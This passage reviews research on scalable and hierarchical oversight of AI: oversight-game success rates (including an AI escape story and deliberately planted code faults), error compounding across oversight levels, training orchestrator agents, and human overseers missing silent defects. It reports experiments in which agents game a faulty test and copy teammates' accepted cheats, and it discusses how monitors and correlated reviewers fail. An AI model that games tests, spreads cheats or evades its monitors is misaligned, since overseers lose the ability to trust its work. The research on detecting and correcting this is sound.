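Engels and colleagues estimated real slopes by having language models play four games: finding a hidden opponent in the party game Mafia, judging a debate, spotting a deliberate fault in a computer program, and stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated story. At a general gap of 400, with the best number of steps, they estimate success rates of 9.4% for the escape story, 10.0% for the program, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In an online post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they add that success falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000, although the paper's curve for debate levels off near 50%.

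The slopes differed between games. Judges of debates improved with general ability, while the debaters did not. In the programming game, the side planting faults gained more from ability than the reviewer, but only because stronger models produced working faults more often, and those faults were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts ahead and gains more from added ability.

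The success rates are weak evidence about real systems. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so Engels and colleagues never observed a gap of 400. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4o, is far behind current ones. The planted faults were often obvious to humans, and describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. The targets deceived because they were prompted to, and the debaters always argued against each other, whereas more advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps and calculated the results for multiple steps.

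### Adding losses and multiplying chances

Yan and Lipton bound an average loss, while Engels and colleagues estimate the probability that every level holds. The two calculations give similar results for short chains. Five levels that each hold 95% of the time all hold with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, while adding the five 5% errors leaves 75%. The results diverge in longer chains. With twenty levels, multiplying the probabilities leaves 36%, while adding the errors leaves 0%.

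The damage from a single failure matters more. If an essay has five equally important arguments and each scores 5% less than it could, the whole essay also scores 5% less, provided that every argument reaches its goal. In the nested chain, one wrongly trusted model undermines every step after it. A real hierarchy could behave either way, depending on whether mistakes spread. A wrong decision about one customer's refund costs the amount of the refund, but wrongly giving an agent access to the company's payments could affect everything the agent does next.

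The same errors can cause both kinds of loss. In the example of 1,000 systems that together make 100 unseen errors an hour, most errors might each affect a single question. But if one in 10,000 were catastrophic, the chance of having avoided a catastrophe would fall to 50% after about 69 hours. Engels and colleagues use this kind of calculation to define a "control half-life" for nested oversight that people have to repeat at regular intervals.

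Multiplying the separate success rates also assumes that the levels fail independently. If each of five levels fails 5% of the time, the chain succeeds 95% of the time when the failures always coincide and 75% of the time when they never do. Shared weaknesses are therefore not a problem for a chain in which every step has to succeed, but they are a serious problem when several levels check the same work. If two reviewers each miss 5% of faults, 0.25% of faults get past both when their misses are independent, but 5% do when they have the same blind spot.

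AI reviewers may well share blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that shared weights, data and training make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's, and that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good way to combine correlated evidence. The paper examines a chain much like nested oversight, in which each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next is safe. Because human approval shapes the agents' work, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. A designer who assumes each level is 95% reliable could be too optimistic about all of them for the same reason.

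Random errors are easier to control. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) models a chain of n steps in which nothing later corrects an error. At each step the system calls a model m times and keeps the most common answer. Suppose there are A possible wrong answers, and the right answer is more probable than any of them by at least γ. The chance of any failure in the whole chain stays below δ if

m ≥ (2/γ²) × ln(A × n / δ)

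With three possible wrong answers, a lead of 0.2 and a permitted failure rate of 5%, a chain of 5 steps needs 286 calls per step, and a chain of 50 steps needs 401, only 40% more. This requires the calls to be independent and the right answer to be the most likely one. If the model systematically tends towards a wrong answer, more calls make that answer more likely to win.

### The book experiment against the assumptions

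Wu and colleagues' book summaries, in which errors compounded from one level to the next, violate assumptions of both models. No policy could have been certain of recognising the invitation to dance in *Pride and Prejudice* from the passage alone, so the goal was not reachable in Yan and Lipton's sense. Their bound also assumes that scores reflect the real loss, but the labellers' ratings left out mistakes inherited from lower levels.

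Wu and colleagues also describe how a novel can convey growing love or resentment through details too minor to include in any chapter summary. Even if every chapter summary were as good as possible, the summary of the book would then miss a main theme. In Yan and Lipton's terms, the system would have no regret, because the error comes from the decision to summarise chapter by chapter.

The proof's result does fit one observation by Wu and colleagues, who generally found that more training on the original passages led to better-rated summaries one level up, though they did not study this systematically. Feedback at the bottom of the tree can therefore improve work higher up, even when the proof's conditions do not hold.

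The all-or-nothing chain of Engels and colleagues is a poor fit for book summarization, because a summary with one wrong detail still has some value. Each level also shortens the text, usually by a factor of five to ten, so some errors probably drop out. The book experiment by Wu and colleagues does give a reason to distrust success rates measured one step at a time. They trained each model on summaries written by an earlier model, but in use it worked from its own summaries, which differed from its training data, especially higher in the tree. Testing one level on familiar inputs would miss this mismatch.

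Even when errors compound, a person with access to the whole tree can trace an isolated fact back to the original text. This makes an error easy to locate, but only once someone suspects it.

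## Agent teams in use and the people who oversee them

Companies now run hierarchical teams of AI agents. An agent called the orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines what they return. The person who set the task is at the top of the hierarchy. Such a team could pass questions up to people and corrections back down, but in most published work, researchers train and test these teams only for speed and task success.

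### How orchestrators learn to delegate

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has published the clearest account of how to train an orchestrator. Its model Kimi K2.5 can direct an "Agent Swarm" of up to 100 subagents working across up to 1,500 coordinated steps, according to the company's *Kimi K2.5* launch page. According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), only the orchestrator learns, and the subagents are fixed copies of the model from earlier in its training. Moonshot froze them because of the credit assignment problem, which is that a team's final result is a poor guide to what each subagent should change. A team can reach the right answer even if one subagent made a mistake, and it can fail even if most of them worked well.

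The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = r_perf + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

The main part of the reward, r_perf, scores the result of the whole task. An orchestrator trained on this alone may end up doing all the work itself, so r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. It could then earn that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

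Moonshot also limits the number of "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of whichever subagent takes longest at each stage. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to hand out work that needs 62 steps in total. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 critical steps, but if they take 21, 21 and 20, it counts as 22. The orchestrator therefore benefits from dividing work evenly, and adding a subagent helps only if it shortens the longest task. On broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the F1 score, which penalises both missed items and wrong ones, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

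None of this training teaches a subagent to ask for help. The reward has no term for raising a question at the right moment, and the subagents are frozen, so they couldn't learn from such a term anyway. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works and finds that freezing the subagents is the most common approach and takes the fewest resources. Some researchers train the orchestrator and subagents together, which lets the subagents improve but is unstable without extra safeguards. Others train each role separately, which takes the most engineering.

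An escalated question is a message, so training agents to escalate well would mean assigning credit to individual messages. Only two of the works in Zhang's survey attach any training signal to messages, and only one estimates what a message contributed. A single reward at the end of 1,500 steps gives very little information about any one step. If that reward is divided equally among all messages, a warning that a plan will fail gets the same credit as a routine message, even though the warning may save the whole task.

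To measure the warning's contribution, a researcher would need to know how the task would have ended without it, but that run never took place. The only method that attempts this replaces a message with alternatives and estimates the outcome of each. For a task with 200 messages and 10 alternatives for each, that means 2,000 estimates. Zhang also found no work that trains a team to be easy for a person to steer while the team is running, which is close to what HHL requires.

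OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed much less than Moonshot. As of 4 May 2026, Zhang found public descriptions of how their coding products, Codex and Claude Code, run several agents in parallel, but no statement on whether either company uses reinforcement learning to train agents to coordinate. In September, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. That is a form of layered oversight, but it concerns the training of one model and does not show how OpenAI trains teams of agents.

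### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic has been more open about how it runs large agent teams. In September 2026 it published the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a much larger team that proved the theorem again two months later.

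| | September run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 (one lead, 999 helpers) |
| Direction during the run | A researcher | The lead agent |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform for formal mathematics | A shared database and code repository |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

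The second team had a considerable head start. Anthropic gave it 47 lemmas that the first team had proved, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones toward it). It also ran on a newer model. The times in the table therefore do not measure how much faster a larger team is.

Apart from these materials, the only structure Anthropic imposed was the hierarchy. It told the lead to split up and assign the work, and told the helpers to check with the lead if a task was unclear. The helpers' questions therefore went no higher than the lead, which was itself an AI. The harness, the software that ran the agents, sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. Oversight was also automatic. A classifier checked every command and file edit in advance, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

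Lean removes the difficulty that HHL is meant to solve. In the OpenAI book experiment, a wrong summary could pass unnoticed to the next level. With Lean, a helper that submits a wrong proof gets an error, whatever the lead believes, so mathematical mistakes cannot accumulate on the way up. The November run shows that a hierarchy can grow to 1,000 agents when a program can check each piece of work. No researcher gave feedback during the run, so it does not test whether human feedback can pass through a hierarchy. It also supports the warning in ARCHES that hierarchy can add capability without adding people.

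How a team is organised also matters when its members stay the same. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of up to 13 points on a test called ProgramLab between ten agents working as one group and the same ten working in separate teams.

### Medical agents that escalate to clinicians

No program can check a medical judgement the way Lean checks a proof. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses a hierarchy of agents for such judgements, modelled on how nurses refer cases to physicians and physicians refer them to specialists. One agent decides what expertise a case needs, and another places the chosen medical agents in up to three tiers. Each medical agent returns a risk rating from low to critical, its confidence in that rating, its reasoning, and a recommendation on whether to escalate. The case can move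 up if any agent in the tier recommends it or if the tier agrees to it. A final agent reads everything and gives the verdict. Under some conditions, the system asks a clinician to intervene.

The system beat the strongest alternative on four of five safety benchmarks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0% on medical triage, against 57.1% for the next best method. Other gains were small. Its 0.7-point lead on SafetyBench, a general test, was less than the reported uncertainty in its own score. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety more than removing any other, and the system did better when its more advanced models were in the lower tiers. This fits the earlier example of 1,000 systems, where most of the unseen errors came from the lowest supervising level.

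In a separate study, clinicians' feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. This is among the most direct evidence that human answers can improve the output of a working AI hierarchy. But the 40% starting accuracy is far below the 62.0% on the benchmark, so the two results are probably not comparable. The clinicians also gave feedback at only one point in the hierarchy, so the study provides little evidence about having people at most levels.

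Kim and colleagues found that requests for human help often came with higher confidence. When agents were more than 90% confident and the system still asked for a clinician, it had usually rated the risk as high or critical. The confidence score describes the risk rating, so an agent can be very sure that a case is dangerous. A hierarchy that used uncertainty sampling would have escalated only low-confidence cases, and clinicians would not have seen many of these.

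A better rule would also account for how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of being wrong in one case, where an error would do 100 units of harm, and a 30% chance in another, where an error would do 2 units. Answering alone risks an average of 5 units of harm in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so the agent should escalate the first, even though it is more sure of its answer there.

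The tier above can also refuse a case and send it back with feedback. This saves the higher tiers time, but it creates a failure that is not among the four dangers listed in ARCHES. A lower agent may correctly ask for help, but an agent in the middle may wrongly decide that nobody further up needs to see the case.

### Correcting a team after one agent has cheated

Feedback from people to agents matters as much, because a person's correction is useful only if the agents below act on it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents on how cheating spreads and what stops it. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test. An agent that could not complete the task as specified had to write "ABORT"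 and explain why, which is in effect an escalation.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked accepted or rejected depending on whether it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents ran on one OpenAI model, but the other OpenAI models that Vaid tested and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

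Rejecting the cheat was a weak remedy. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the code cheated. When the labels came from the automatic check, most agents copied even a rejected cheat. Vaid tried several other corrections, and their effects varied widely:

| Correction | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
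| Honest agent's note in the record of accepted work | 96% | 93% |
| Honest agent's warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Warnings in networks of 256 agents, after three rounds | 30% | 12% |

After a warning in the chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. A hierarchy that lets work through and audits it later would therefore send many corrections too late. Even rejected cheats spread, perhaps because they show other agents how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. A supervisor might do better to remove the code from the shared record, but Vaid leaves this for future research.

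Replacing the agents might also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%.

These agents were teammates, and none had authority over another. The reviewer could only attach a label, and Vaid had planted the line about the audit in the record. Agents might pay more attention to a direct order from a supervisor or a person. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Even so, the experiments make it unsafe to assume that a correction worked just because the hierarchy delivered it.

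### What human overseers notice

People have to notice that something is wrong before they can send a correction. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the checks, and sometimes passed them despite a defect. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

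In interviews before the experiment, 12 regular AI users described similar habits. One would check a system's work at first, then stop once it seemed to be doing a good job. Several did not notice that they had stopped paying attention until something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

Because the researchers controlled the defects, they knew what each participant had missed and could compare the same person's performance on all three kinds of output. But each participant supervised only one agent, so the experiment can't show whether a person supervising 100 agents, with less time for each, would miss more or learn to rely on better tools. Fleet-DAgger tested a few supervisors with many robots, though AI agents stood in for the supervisors in its large simulations.

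Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Interviews like these can show how people fit oversight into real jobs, which a laboratory task cannot, but they do not measure how many defects the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 used agents regularly, so less experienced developers may well find oversight harder.

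A developer who trusts the tests will miss silent defects and cheats like those in Vaid's experiments, which passed every visible test. Approving such code from a single agent leaves one bad piece of work to fix later, but in a team with a shared record, the approval could also encourage other agents to write similar code.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents also wears down the skills that oversight requires. People who mostly approve what an agent has done get less practice at the task and lose track of the situation, so they are least prepared when they need to intervene. The paper recommends rotating overseers and building in deliberate pauses for thought. It argues from earlier research, including the interviews with 17 developers, and shares an author with that study, so it should not count as separate confirmation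 of the interview findings. If the argument is right, it further weakens Critch and Krueger's hope that putting people at most levels would preserve their skills.

Setting limits in advance looks easiest to extend to many agents of the forms of oversight the developers described, because one person can write a rule once for all of them. Watching and reviewing take more time with every agent added. But a careless rule also applies to every agent. Vaid traced much of the early cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated before seeing anyone else do so, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it.
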